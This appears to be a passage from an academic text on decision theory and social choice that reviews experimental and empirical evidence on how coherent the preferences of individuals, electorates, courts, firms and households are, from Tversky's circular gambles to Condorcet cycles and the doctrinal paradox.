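Michael Bratman accepts that groups can intend things but requires less of them than Pettit does. In his earlier work, two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it, each intends this partly because the other does, and all of this is common knowledge between them. The intention exists only in their two minds. Pettit objects that a group could meet these conditions and still contradict itself from one month to the next, and so lack the unity he expects of an agent.

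Bratman's *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022) extends his account to institutions, which can have intentions because their members follow accepted procedures for settling what to do. He denies that an institution must also have a dense web of consistent beliefs and values behind each intention. Suppose a university's governing body votes to give extra weight to applicants from the surrounding region. Some members want to repay the taxpayers, others want fuller lecture halls, and a few are trading votes for a new laboratory. The university now has a policy that guides its staff and that applicants can rely on, even if it has no view about what universities owe taxpayers.

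This fits the abortion case, where most members agreed on what to do but disagreed about why. It also weakens Pettit's inference that a group with a purpose has a mind that must be consistent throughout. But an institution's intentions still have to fit with one another and with the facts it relies on. If the university has promised every new student a room, it can't plan to admit 1,000 students and provide only 800 rooms, even if its members have many good reasons for each plan.

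## How coherent individual people are

Individual people rarely keep a record of their preferences, unlike a university, which can check a promise of rooms to 1,000 students against its minutes. Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on how well people's choices fit together without such a record. Most people come fairly close to choosing as if they had a single ranking, but hardly anyone does so all the time.

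### Circular choices between gambles

The most famous evidence for circular preferences comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), in which the psychologist Amos Tversky asked Harvard students to choose between pairs of these gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

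Each gamble appeared on a card that stated the prize but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some students to overlook the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize. He expected the same students to notice the bigger difference between a and e, and choose e for its better chance. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

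Tversky gave 18 students a short test and kept the eight who showed signs of circular preferences. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose 20 times between each pair of gambles. One student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but also chose e over a 85 per cent of the time. For six of the eight, their usual choices formed a circle. One of them described the method Tversky had predicted. When asked whether it might make his preferences circular, he answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

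Tversky had designed the gambles to bring out circular preferences and did not claim that they are common. Of 36 other students, 13 passed his screening test with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the differences between the gambles' chances of winning.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) challenged the usual reading of these results. It describes an academic who meets her student three days a week, at whichever of two proposed places is closer to her classroom that day. On Mondays the alumni centre is closest, then the library, then the coffee shop. On Wednesdays the order is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. These are the rankings of Condorcet's three voters, one for each day. Over a term her usual choices therefore form a circle, because she picks the alumni centre over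 the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Yet on any given day she ranks the places by distance.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test. Any ranking of three options A, B and C can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If each of a person's choices comes from some ranking, even if the ranking keeps changing, the percentages for the three statements can't add up to more than 200. The academic's percentages add up to exactly 200. Someone who chose A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, and C over A 30 per cent, would reach 210, so changes of ranking alone could not explain those choices.

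Tversky's student chose a over c 70 per cent of the time, c over e 60 per cent and e over a 85 per cent, a total of 215 per cent. But he made only 20 choices per pair, and Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that chance could easily produce results like his. Only one of the eight students exceeded the limit by more than chance would explain. When they repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles, again only one student did, on two of the sets.

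This shows that the evidence for circular preferences was weaker than most psychologists had thought, but not that the students had stable preferences. The academic's ranking changed because she was teaching in a different building. Nothing comparable changed for the students, so if their rankings shifted from one choice to the next, they were coherent at each moment but not over the session.

### Using response times to find real circles

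People usually choose more slowly and less consistently between options they like about equally. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use this pattern to separate circular preferences from noise, meaning random variation in what people choose. They infer a preference for x over y only if the person chose x more often overall and at least as often as y among her quick choices, wherever the cutoff for "quick" is set.

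Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied this test to two earlier experiments, in which 60 people made 960 choices each and 30 people made 200 each. One participant chose a 41 per cent chance of $400 over a 38 per cent chance of $425 in 65 per cent of trials. He chose the $425 gamble over a 35 per cent chance of $450 in 90 per cent of trials, but the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 60 per cent. All three preferences passed the test, so the researchers count this as a real circle.

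In the larger experiment, the test could identify every preference in only about 21 per cent of the sets of gambles that might have formed a circle, and the average participant had circular preferences in 19 per cent of those. In the smaller experiment, the figures were about 54 per cent and 14 per cent. In many of the circles, as in Tversky's, people accepted a series of small trade-offs and then reversed them all at once.

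Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain these circles. Their proof assumes that we know how often a person would choose each option in the long run, but 20 choices give only a rough estimate. The participant above chose the 35 per cent chance of $450 over the 41 per cent chance of $400 in 12 of 20 trials. A fair coin would land heads at least 12 times in 20 flips about a quarter of the time, so some of the circles may still be due to chance.

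Other attempts to settle the question have met similar objections. In *Predictably Intransitive Preferences*, Pogrebna and Butler (2018) found evidence of circular preferences by both Tversky's standard and the stricter limit of 200. Michael Birnbaum replied that changing preferences and ordinary mistakes could together produce the same choices.

*Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments on when circular preferences appear, using the statistical methods Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. Some participants had circular preferences, but preferences were transitive much more often when the display made it easy to judge each option as a whole. This fits Tversky's explanation, since someone who gives each gamble an overall value before comparing it with others can't have circular preferences. Psychologists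 still disagree about what people do when they compare options feature by feature. *Violations of transitive preference* (2024) contrasts the idea that people ignore small differences with the idea that they weigh every difference, but not in proportion to its size.

### Budget choices and Afriat's index

Economists also test coherence by looking at what people buy. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, they infer that she likes the first at least as much. If the other basket would have left her with money to spare, they infer that she likes the first more, because she could have bought the other basket and something extra.

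*The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* illustrates the method with a shopper who has $8 to spend on apples and oranges each day. On Monday, oranges cost $2 and apples cost $1, and the shopper buys three oranges and two apples. On Tuesday, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two oranges and three apples.

| | Monday's basket | Tuesday's basket |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at Monday's prices | $8 | $7 |
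| Cost at Tuesday's prices | $7 | $8 |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket and had $1 left, so she seems to prefer Monday's basket. By the same reasoning, her Tuesday purchase implies she prefers Tuesday's, so no single ranking of the baskets fits both purchases.

The economist Sydney Afriat devised an index of how serious such a contradiction is. Under this index, a purchase counts as evidence against another basket only if that basket would have cost less than a certain fraction of the budget. With a fraction of 7/8, the other basket would have to cost less than $7. Neither does, so the contradiction disappears. The index is the largest fraction that removes every contradiction, here 7/8, or 0.875. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. Suppose this shopper had instead spent all her money on the more expensive fruit each day, buying four oranges on Monday and four apples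 on Tuesday. Each basket would have cost only $4 at the other day's prices, and she would have scored 0.5.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues used the index to study 1,182 adults from a panel of Dutch households. Each participant divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, with different prices each time. They knew that only one account would pay out and that each had an equal chance. The average score was 0.88, so a typical participant was about as inconsistent as the fruit buyer. People with more education and higher incomes tended to score higher.

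A high score does not prove good judgment or deliberation. Someone who spent every budget entirely on apples would score 1 even if she needed other food. The worm in the paper on bacterial foods has about 300 nerve cells, and it also chooses as if it were maximising utility. An agent can therefore pass the test without weighing its values from a single point of view, which Rovane thinks deliberation requires.

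### Finding preference gaps

The Dutch participants had to spend each budget and Tversky's students had to pick a gamble, so neither group could report having no preference. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) describes an online experiment with more than 1,300 people that did allow this. Participants compared bets on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One bet paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it was not. Participants could say that they preferred one bet, liked both equally, or didn't know.

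Nielsen and Rigotti did not want people to answer "don't know" just because they hoped the experimenters would toss a coin for them. So they estimated each participant's preferences from her other answers, and paid her according to what she would probably choose in a question she never saw. This gave her a reason to say "don't know" if her answer would have been a poor guide to what she wanted.

In the main experiment, 39 per cent of participants reported at least one gap. Gaps made up only about 3 per cent of all comparisons, and about 7 per cent of those made by people who reported any. People took longest over these answers and tended to give them when the two bets were very different, both of which suggest that they were not simply using "don't know" to mean "equally good". When the bets were more complicated and their odds less clear, 76 per cent reported a gap.

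Participants also faced the same comparisons in a version where they had to choose. They violated transitivity much more often in this version, and the gaps and ties they had reported in the other version could explain about a third of these violations. 95 per cent of participants said they preferred one bet when they were free to skip the question, but chose the other when they had to pick. Nielsen and Rigotti treat such reversals as indirect signs of a gap, and only 2 per cent of participants showed neither direct nor indirect signs.

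The 39 per cent figure is better evidence than the 98 per cent who showed some sign, because a person can reverse herself just by slipping once while answering many questions. Nielsen and Rigotti point out that reversals were most common on the questions where other people reported gaps, which suggests that reversals and gaps have a common cause. But if those questions were hard, we would also expect more mistakes on them.

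The gaps seemed to come mainly from unsettled tastes, such as uncertainty about how much risk to accept. 36 per cent of people who were sure how likely a verb was still reported a gap, compared with 43 per cent of those who were unsure. Telling participants the exact probability made almost no difference.

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that this method does not guarantee that honest answers pay best, and that it gives people no way to show that they would rather toss a coin than choose either bet. Their own experiment concerns gaps in belief. Participants bet on which of two shapes was larger, for a fixed prize, so taste did not matter. Participants also compared a bet on each shape with lotteries that had a known chance of winning the same prize. For each bet, they could name a range of chances for which they would accept a coin toss between the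 bet and the lottery.

Suppose a woman gives a range of 45 to 55 per cent for both shapes. Indifference can't explain this, because if she were indifferent between the bet and a 46 per cent lottery, she should prefer a 54 per cent lottery to the bet. The same reasoning applies when the law firm adds $1,000 and the lawyer-clarinettist remains torn.

A taste for hedging can't explain it either. When the lottery has a 54 per cent chance of winning, she accepts a coin toss between the lottery and either bet, although she could have had the lottery for certain.

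| Option | Chance of winning if the left shape is larger | Chance of winning if the right shape is larger |
|---|---|---|
| The lottery | 54% | 54% |
| Toss between the lottery and a bet on the left | 77% | 27% |
| Toss between the lottery and a bet on the right | 27% | 77% |
| Toss between the two tosses | 52% | 52% |

If she had a complete ranking, her answers would mean that she liked each of the first two tosses at least as much as the lottery. If she also had a taste for hedging, she would like a toss between those two tosses at least as much as the lottery. But that toss gives her a 52 per cent chance of the prize whichever shape is larger, and nobody who wants the prize would like that as much as the lottery's 54 per cent chance. A gap in her ranking avoids this problem, because she may accept a toss between two options she can't rank.

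In the experiment by Halevy and colleagues, many choices fitted ordinary expected utility theory. When they didn't, often no complete ranking could explain them, even one with a taste for hedging. Many participants showed this pattern in only some rounds. They tended to spend longer on the rounds where they named a range, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

### The same choices from different causes

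Even careful experiments can leave several explanations open. Suppose the lawyer-clarinettist faced her two job offers 20 times, without remembering her earlier answers, and chose law 12 times. She might have a slight preference for law and sometimes make mistakes, or have no settled preference. She might also have a part that wants security and a part that wants music, each in control some of the time. Adding a small bonus to the law job would help distinguish between some of these explanations.

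| Explanation | Likely effect of the bonus |
|---|---|
| Slight preference for law, with mistakes | She chooses law somewhat more often |
| Indifference | She chooses law almost every time |
| Preference gap | Little or no change |
| Two parts that take turns | Little or no change |

The bonus can't distinguish a gap in someone's preferences from a conflict between parts of them, and neither can the mathematics. The theories of incomplete preference that Nielsen and Rigotti tested use the same unanimity rule as Wentworth's pizza committee. The utility functions in that rule could describe one person who hasn't settled what they value, or several parts of a person, each with definite preferences.

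Noise can also produce apparent preference reversals like those of the students who compared two jobs by salary and vacation. In a common version, people choose a safe bet over a risky one but put a higher price on the risky one. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) shows that if people differ enough from one another and answer with enough noise, stable preferences could produce most combinations of choices and prices. A mismatch between choices and prices is therefore weak evidence of unstable preferences unless we know something about the noise. But even with noise, stable preferences can't explain some experimental results.

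Some reversals are systematic rather than random. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* describes someone who compares three apartments on seven features and picks the one that is best on the most features. Apartment 1 is best on three features and the others on two each, so she picks apartment 1. If apartment 2 becomes unavailable, she switches to apartment 3, because it beats apartment 1 on four of the seven. She would switch every time, because she is following a fixed rule.

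Two recent studies of people who vary or mix their choices show how hard it is to tell these causes apart. In an experiment registered in June 2025, Adeney found that a taste for mixing could explain less than 15 per cent of observations, while about 75 per cent fitted choices that vary at random. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) found that people switched more between the same two lotteries when the lotteries' most noticeable features favoured different options, such as when one had a better chance of the top prize and the other had a smaller chance of the worst result. The difficulty of the task did not explain the switching. We would expect this pattern from someone with conflicting values, but it doesn't show whether each value belongs to a separate part of her.

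### Whether incoherence hurts people

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched the research literature for evidence that people lose anything by being incoherent. They found very little, and few signs that anyone exploits incoherent people with money pumps outside the laboratory. They argue that we should judge a way of deciding by how well it works where people use it, not by whether it is consistent.

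One of Tversky's examples supports them. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so when two applicants' scores differ by less than three points, he prefers the one with more experience. Suppose he has three applicants.

| Applicant | Test score | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 6 |
| 2 | 112 | 4 |
| 3 | 114 | 2 |

He prefers applicant 1 to applicant 2, and applicant 2 to applicant 3, because the first in each pair has more experience. But he prefers applicant 3 to applicant 1 because applicant 3 has the higher score. His rule makes his preferences circular, but it also stops him from rejecting experienced people over score differences that may mean nothing. He could avoid the circle by giving each applicant an overall mark, but he might then trust the scores too much.

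The best reply is that incoherence can leave people worse off even if nobody exploits them. If the fruit buyer had shopped differently on Monday, she could have had the basket she bought on Tuesday and an extra apple. Nobody took the apple from her, so she may never notice the loss. Small losses like this might add up over many decisions about saving and spending.

The Dutch study offers some support for this. Choi and colleagues found that when the person in charge of a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher for consistency, the household had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth on average. The link remained after they accounted for income, education and several other differences between households.

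This doesn't show that consistency makes people richer. Careful people may both concentrate better on 25 similar questions and manage their savings more closely. Wealthier people may also have had more practice at dividing money between investments, which is what the experiment asked them to do. To find out whether consistency itself increases wealth, researchers would have to make some people more consistent and see whether they later became wealthier than similar people who had not changed.

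## How coherent groups are

The Dutch study tested only one member of each household, so its scores describe individuals, not families. To judge how coherent a group is, we need a baseline, and the simplest is how often the group's majorities would contradict one another if its members formed their views at random.

### What chance alone predicts

Each of three voters can rank three options in six ways, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. The majority's preferences run in a circle only if the voters hold Condorcet's three rankings, or the same three in reverse. The voters can divide either set among themselves in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6 per cent, produce a circle. With a very large number of voters, the chance rises to about 8.8 per cent.

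The doctrinal paradox is more likely. It occurs when a court accepts two premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Each judge can accept both premises, only the first, only the second, or neither, so three judges can combine their views in 64 ways. The court contradicts itself if one judge accepts both premises, another only the first, and the third only the second. That happens in six of the 64 combinations, or 9.4 per cent.

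In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List (2001) calculated how the chance that a group's collective judgments are inconsistent changes with the size of the group and the pattern of opinion within it.

| Chance that a member accepts both premises / only the first / only the second / neither | 3 members | 11 members | 101 members | 1,001 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
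| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 30% / 25% / 25% / 20% | 11% | 32% | 71% | over 99% |
| 55% / 20% / 20% / 5% | 13% | 30% | 16% | under 1% |

When opinion is random, each premise wins a majority half the time, so both win a quarter of the time. Only about a quarter of members accept the conclusion, so it almost never wins a majority in a large group. In the second row, each premise has 55 per cent support but the conclusion has only 30 per cent, and a large group is almost certain to contradict itself. In the third row, the conclusion has majority support too, and the chance of contradiction approaches zero as the group grows.

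List thinks patterns like the second row are plausible, and suggests in the 2005 version of the paper that the doctrinal paradox is likely under plausible conditions. If both premises are true and each member has a 60 per cent chance of being right about each, independently of the other, only 36 per cent of members will accept both. Members would need about a 71 per cent chance of being right about each premise before a large group could expect a majority for the conclusion, and about 87 per cent if there were five premises. Circular preferences, by contrast, become rare in large groups if members are even slightly more likely to favour the best option.

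For a small court the danger is smaller. With three judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the chance of the paradox is 12 per cent, and with judges who are right 80 per cent of the time it is 10 per cent. Real judges' views on the two premises may also be correlated, which would make the paradox less likely. The paradox arises only when some judges accept just one premise, and few will do so if those who sympathise with the plaintiff tend to accept both premises and those who don't tend to reject both.

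### Elections

Researchers can look for circles directly in ranked ballots, usually by checking whether some candidate would beat each of the others in a two-way contest. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) did this for nearly 2,000 elections and a large set of online polls.

| Source | Number of votes held | No candidate beats all the others |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 2 |
| Scotland | 1,070 | 14 |
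| Australia | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 |

The American elections had five candidates on average. If voters ranked five candidates at random, about a quarter of large elections would have no such winner, but fewer than one in 200 of the American elections had none. In the online polls the figure was 26 per cent, but these polls are often small, and a tie between two options is enough to leave a poll without a winner. In *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, McCune and Wilson (2026) reduced 1,854 elections from the same three countries to three candidates each and found that more than 99 per cent had a candidate who beat both others.

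One of the two American exceptions was a 2021 race for the Minneapolis city council. Head to head, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Worlobah won the seat because the rules eliminated Gordon first. McCune and Wilson also ranked the three by a Borda count, with two points for first place and one for second. Many voters had listed only one candidate, so McCune and Wilson had to decide how many points to give the candidates left off a ballot. The race was so close that this choice changed who came last. Worlobah came last if those candidates got no points, Gordon if they got half a point, and Arab if they got one.

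Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, included countries without ranked ballots by turning survey ratings of parties and candidates into rankings. Across 253 national elections in 59 countries, they found one circle at the top, in Peru's 2011 presidential election. It disappeared when they gave more weight to groups of voters that the survey had under-represented. Five of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates had circular majorities.

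Their explanation is that most voters judge parties largely by how far left or right they are. Enough voters do this that few rank the middle party last. The Dutch election of 2017 shows why this matters even when majorities are narrow. In a sample of 938 people, the conservative VVD led the green GroenLinks by eight people, and the centrist D66 led the VVD by 15. Two small shifts in opinion would have made the majority preferences circular. But only people who ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last would have pushed both results in the required direction, and just 50 people did. Random changes in the sample would mostly have added people who helped one shift but cancelled the other.

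An electorate can lack a clear favourite even when its preferences contain no circles. Barbaro and Kurella cite Desai and Kalandrakis, who studied 196 parliamentary elections and found that usually no party strictly beat every other, although each election had at least one party that no other could beat.

Circles may be more common where there is no shared left–right scale. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) treats many kinds of ranking as elections, including results from Formula 1 and the Tour de France. One option beat all the others in 86 per cent of these elections. Among rankings of cities, one city beat all the others in only 37 per cent, and in another 28 per cent some city was unbeaten but tied with another. About a third of the city rankings had no unbeaten city.

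### Riker, Mackie and alleged circles in legislatures

William Riker drew on Arrow's theorem and also argued that circles occur often in practice. In one of his examples, from 1846, President Polk asked the House of Representatives for money to begin acquiring land from Mexico. Northern Democrats proposed an amendment, the Wilmot Proviso, to ban slavery in that land. Riker claimed that the House's preferences ran in a circle among granting the money, granting it with the ban, and granting nothing.

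In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the political scientist Gerry Mackie re-examines Riker's cases and rejects them. He argues that Riker misread a vote in the record of the Wilmot debate. Riker also saw a cycle in the American Constitutional Convention's votes on how to choose a president. Mackie replies that Riker treated similar proposals as identical, so delegates voting on different things seemed to contradict themselves. In a later chapter, *Other cycles debunked*, he reviews every remaining published claim of a cycle he could find, including one about a choice between sales, income and excise taxes in 1932.

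Mackie's work weakens Riker's claim that circles are common, but voting records can't show how rare they are. A legislature seldom votes on every pair of options, so it may adopt one without finding out that it prefers another, and a circle can go unrecorded. Members may also vote against their real preferences to keep a worse option from winning later, which can hide a circle or create the appearance of one.

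The legal scholar Saul Levmore defends the theory behind Riker's view in *Public Choice Defended*, a review of Mackie's book. Suppose most members of a legislature would rather give $1 billion in aid to Egypt than to Greece or Turkey. An opponent can try to split that majority by proposing $1.2 billion instead, or a condition that Egypt spend the money in the United States. Levmore thinks that someone who made enough new proposals could probably create a circle. Mackie considers such circles harmless when the options barely differ, but Levmore answers that $200 million matters a lot to members whose favourite programme would lose it.

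This helps explain why elections and legislatures might differ. Voters choose from a fixed list of candidates whom they can place from left to right, but legislators can add new options to divide their opponents. Levmore doesn't conclude that democracy is meaningless. If one option would beat all the others, a legislature that keeps voting on amendments will still find it, provided members vote sincerely. If there is no such option, the result will be somewhat arbitrary, but a majority will have preferred it to some alternative.

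### Assemblies and courts

The French Constituent Assembly of 1789 may have come close to a doctrinal paradox when it considered whether to have two legislative chambers. List, in *Collective Wisdom*, gives a simplified version of the political theorist Jon Elster's account, in which three factions of about equal size disagreed.

| Faction | Is a stable regime desirable? | Would two chambers make it stable? | Have two chambers? |
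|---|---|---|---|
| Reactionaries | No | Yes | No |
| Moderates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radicals | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The Assembly voted on only the last of the three questions and rejected the second chamber, so it never had to face the contradiction between its majorities. Elster thinks separate votes on the reasons might have led to the opposite result, but only if the factions had voted honestly, and the reactionaries would have had good reason not to.

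American Supreme Court justices usually explain their votes, so contradictions on the Court are easier to see. In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater* (1949), the Court considered whether Congress could let residents of the District of Columbia bring certain cases in federal courts. Three justices relied on Congress's power over the District. Two others thought the District counted as a state for this purpose. The Court therefore upheld the law by five votes to four, although six justices rejected the first argument and seven rejected the second.

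In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), a single justice prevented a similar result. The defendant had confessed in prison to a murder, and the Court had to decide whether he should get a new trial. He should get one if the confession was coerced, unless the law allowed courts to overlook harmless errors of this kind and this error was harmless.

| Justices | Was the confession coerced? | Can courts overlook such an error if it was harmless? | Was it harmless? | New trial, by their own reasoning? |
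|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Scalia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Souter | No | Yes | No view given | No |

Five justices thought the confession was coerced, and five thought the error was not harmless. Together, these findings required a new trial, but only four justices favoured one by their own reasoning. Justice Kennedy did not think the confession was coerced, but he accepted the majority's finding that it was and voted for a new trial to give the lower court a clear instruction. His vote made the Court's decision consistent with its findings, but it also gave a new trial to a man whose conviction five justices would have upheld.

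Two famous cases show that the same court can handle the problem in opposite ways, but they aren't enough to establish how often courts contradict themselves. For courts that announce only who won, there is no obvious rate to measure. Ordinary people also don't seem to have a fixed rule for handling the problem. The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon found in experiments that the framing of a case affects whether people resolve the paradox by following the group's reasons or its conclusion.

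Voters who decide several questions at once can also end up with a combination that hardly anyone wants. List cites a study of three related environmental measures on California's ballot in 1990. Voters passed two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6 per cent of those sampled had voted for that combination. The results were consistent, since no law tied the three measures together. A contradiction would arise if the state had to draw a conclusion from all three results and most voters rejected that conclusion.

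### Firms that leave their goals in conflict

Companies often face conflicts like these and can't settle them all by voting. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argued that companies leave most of them unresolved. They described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who want different things. The way a firm makes decisions can allow its goals to remain inconsistent for years.

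Suppose a furniture company's sales office wants to fill every unusual order quickly, while its factory wants to make long runs of the same chair. A utility maximiser would need to know how much saving would justify a given delay. Cyert and March describe a firm that can manage without knowing this. It sets an acceptable level for each goal, such as delivery within three weeks and a cost below $80 a chair, and accepts any plan that meets both. It also lets each department handle its own part of the problem. If the goals still conflict, the firm attends to them at different times. It rushes orders after a month of customer complaints and returns to long runs when costs have risen too far.

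Someone comparing the firm's decisions in March and June might conclude that its preferences had reversed. The firm may lose money by switching back and forth, as an agent with circular preferences would. But Cyert and March thought that firms usually have some slack, meaning more resources than they need, and that this lets them satisfy conflicting demands without working out a trade-off. Their account implies that the conflict is harder to avoid when money is short.

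Later research gives some support to the idea that firms pursue goals one at a time. Henrich Greve (2008) studied Norwegian insurance companies, which wanted to be both profitable and large. Companies below their target size tended to grow, and grew more when their profits were already satisfactory. We would expect this if managers turned to size once they stopped worrying about profit, but profitable companies can also more easily pay for growth.

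Sendil Ethiraj and Daniel Levinthal (2009) used computer simulations to test whether ignoring some goals could help organisations. When the simulated organisations pursued many loosely related goals at once, they often got stuck, because almost any change made something worse. They did better when they concentrated on a few goals, gave different goals to different units, or pursued them at different times. The veto committee that stays with mushroom pizza gets stuck for the same reason. Simulations can't show how common this is in real firms, but these show that demanding a consistent answer to everything at once can prevent improvement.

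### Households and small teams

Economists have applied similar consistency tests to couples and to people living alone. In *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (1998), Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori ran one such test on Canadian spending data. If a household has a single utility function, the effect of the price of food on its demand for clothes should equal the effect of the price of clothes on its demand for food, after adjusting for how price changes affect what the household can afford. Single people's spending met this condition, but couples' spending did not.

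The couples' spending fitted a model proposed by Browning and Chiappori, in which each partner has consistent preferences and the two reach efficient bargains, but prices and incomes affect how much weight each partner has. Suppose a woman's pay rises by $5,000 and her husband's falls by the same amount. A household with one utility function would spend as before, because its total income is unchanged. But if her larger income gives her more say, the household may buy more of what she wants. The couples' spending also fits Ngo's picture of partners who keep bargaining.

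Small teams do better than individuals on some tests. In one problem, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Many judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This breaks the laws of probability, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin (2010) found that people made this mistake less often when they could discuss the problem in pairs, and less often still in groups of three.

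One good explanation is that only one member has to notice the mistake. If each person has a 40 per cent chance of spotting it and can then convince the others, a group of three will avoid it 1 − 0.6³ = 78 per cent of the time. This advantage should be smaller when nobody can show that an answer is wrong. John Bone, John Hey and John Suckling (1999) tested whether groups' choices between lotteries fitted expected utility better than individuals' choices did, and found that they generally did not. As the Allais choices show, many people see nothing to correct in choices that violate expected utility, so discussion is less likely to change them.

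### Why a group is coherent

A group can pass a consistency test because its members agree, because one person makes its decisions, or because its procedure resolves conflicts. These groups can look alike until their members begin to disagree.

| Source of coherence | What happens when disagreement grows |
|---|---|
| Members have similar views, or disagree along one line | Majorities may begin to contradict one another |
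| One person decides | The group stays as coherent as that person is |
| The procedure repairs conflicts | The group stays consistent, but may overrule a majority or reach no view |

National electorates are coherent mostly because their opinions line up from left to right, and the voting rules would not keep them coherent if that changed. The Supreme Court's decision in *Fulminante* was consistent because a justice followed the Court's finding instead of his own. Bodies such as the United Nations Security Council avoid contradictions by requiring broad agreement, but List notes that they often have to suspend judgment as a result.

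Researchers therefore need to know how a group decides before they can interpret its score. If one partner makes every purchase, a couple's spending could pass Browning and Chiappori's test even though the other partner's preferences never affected it.
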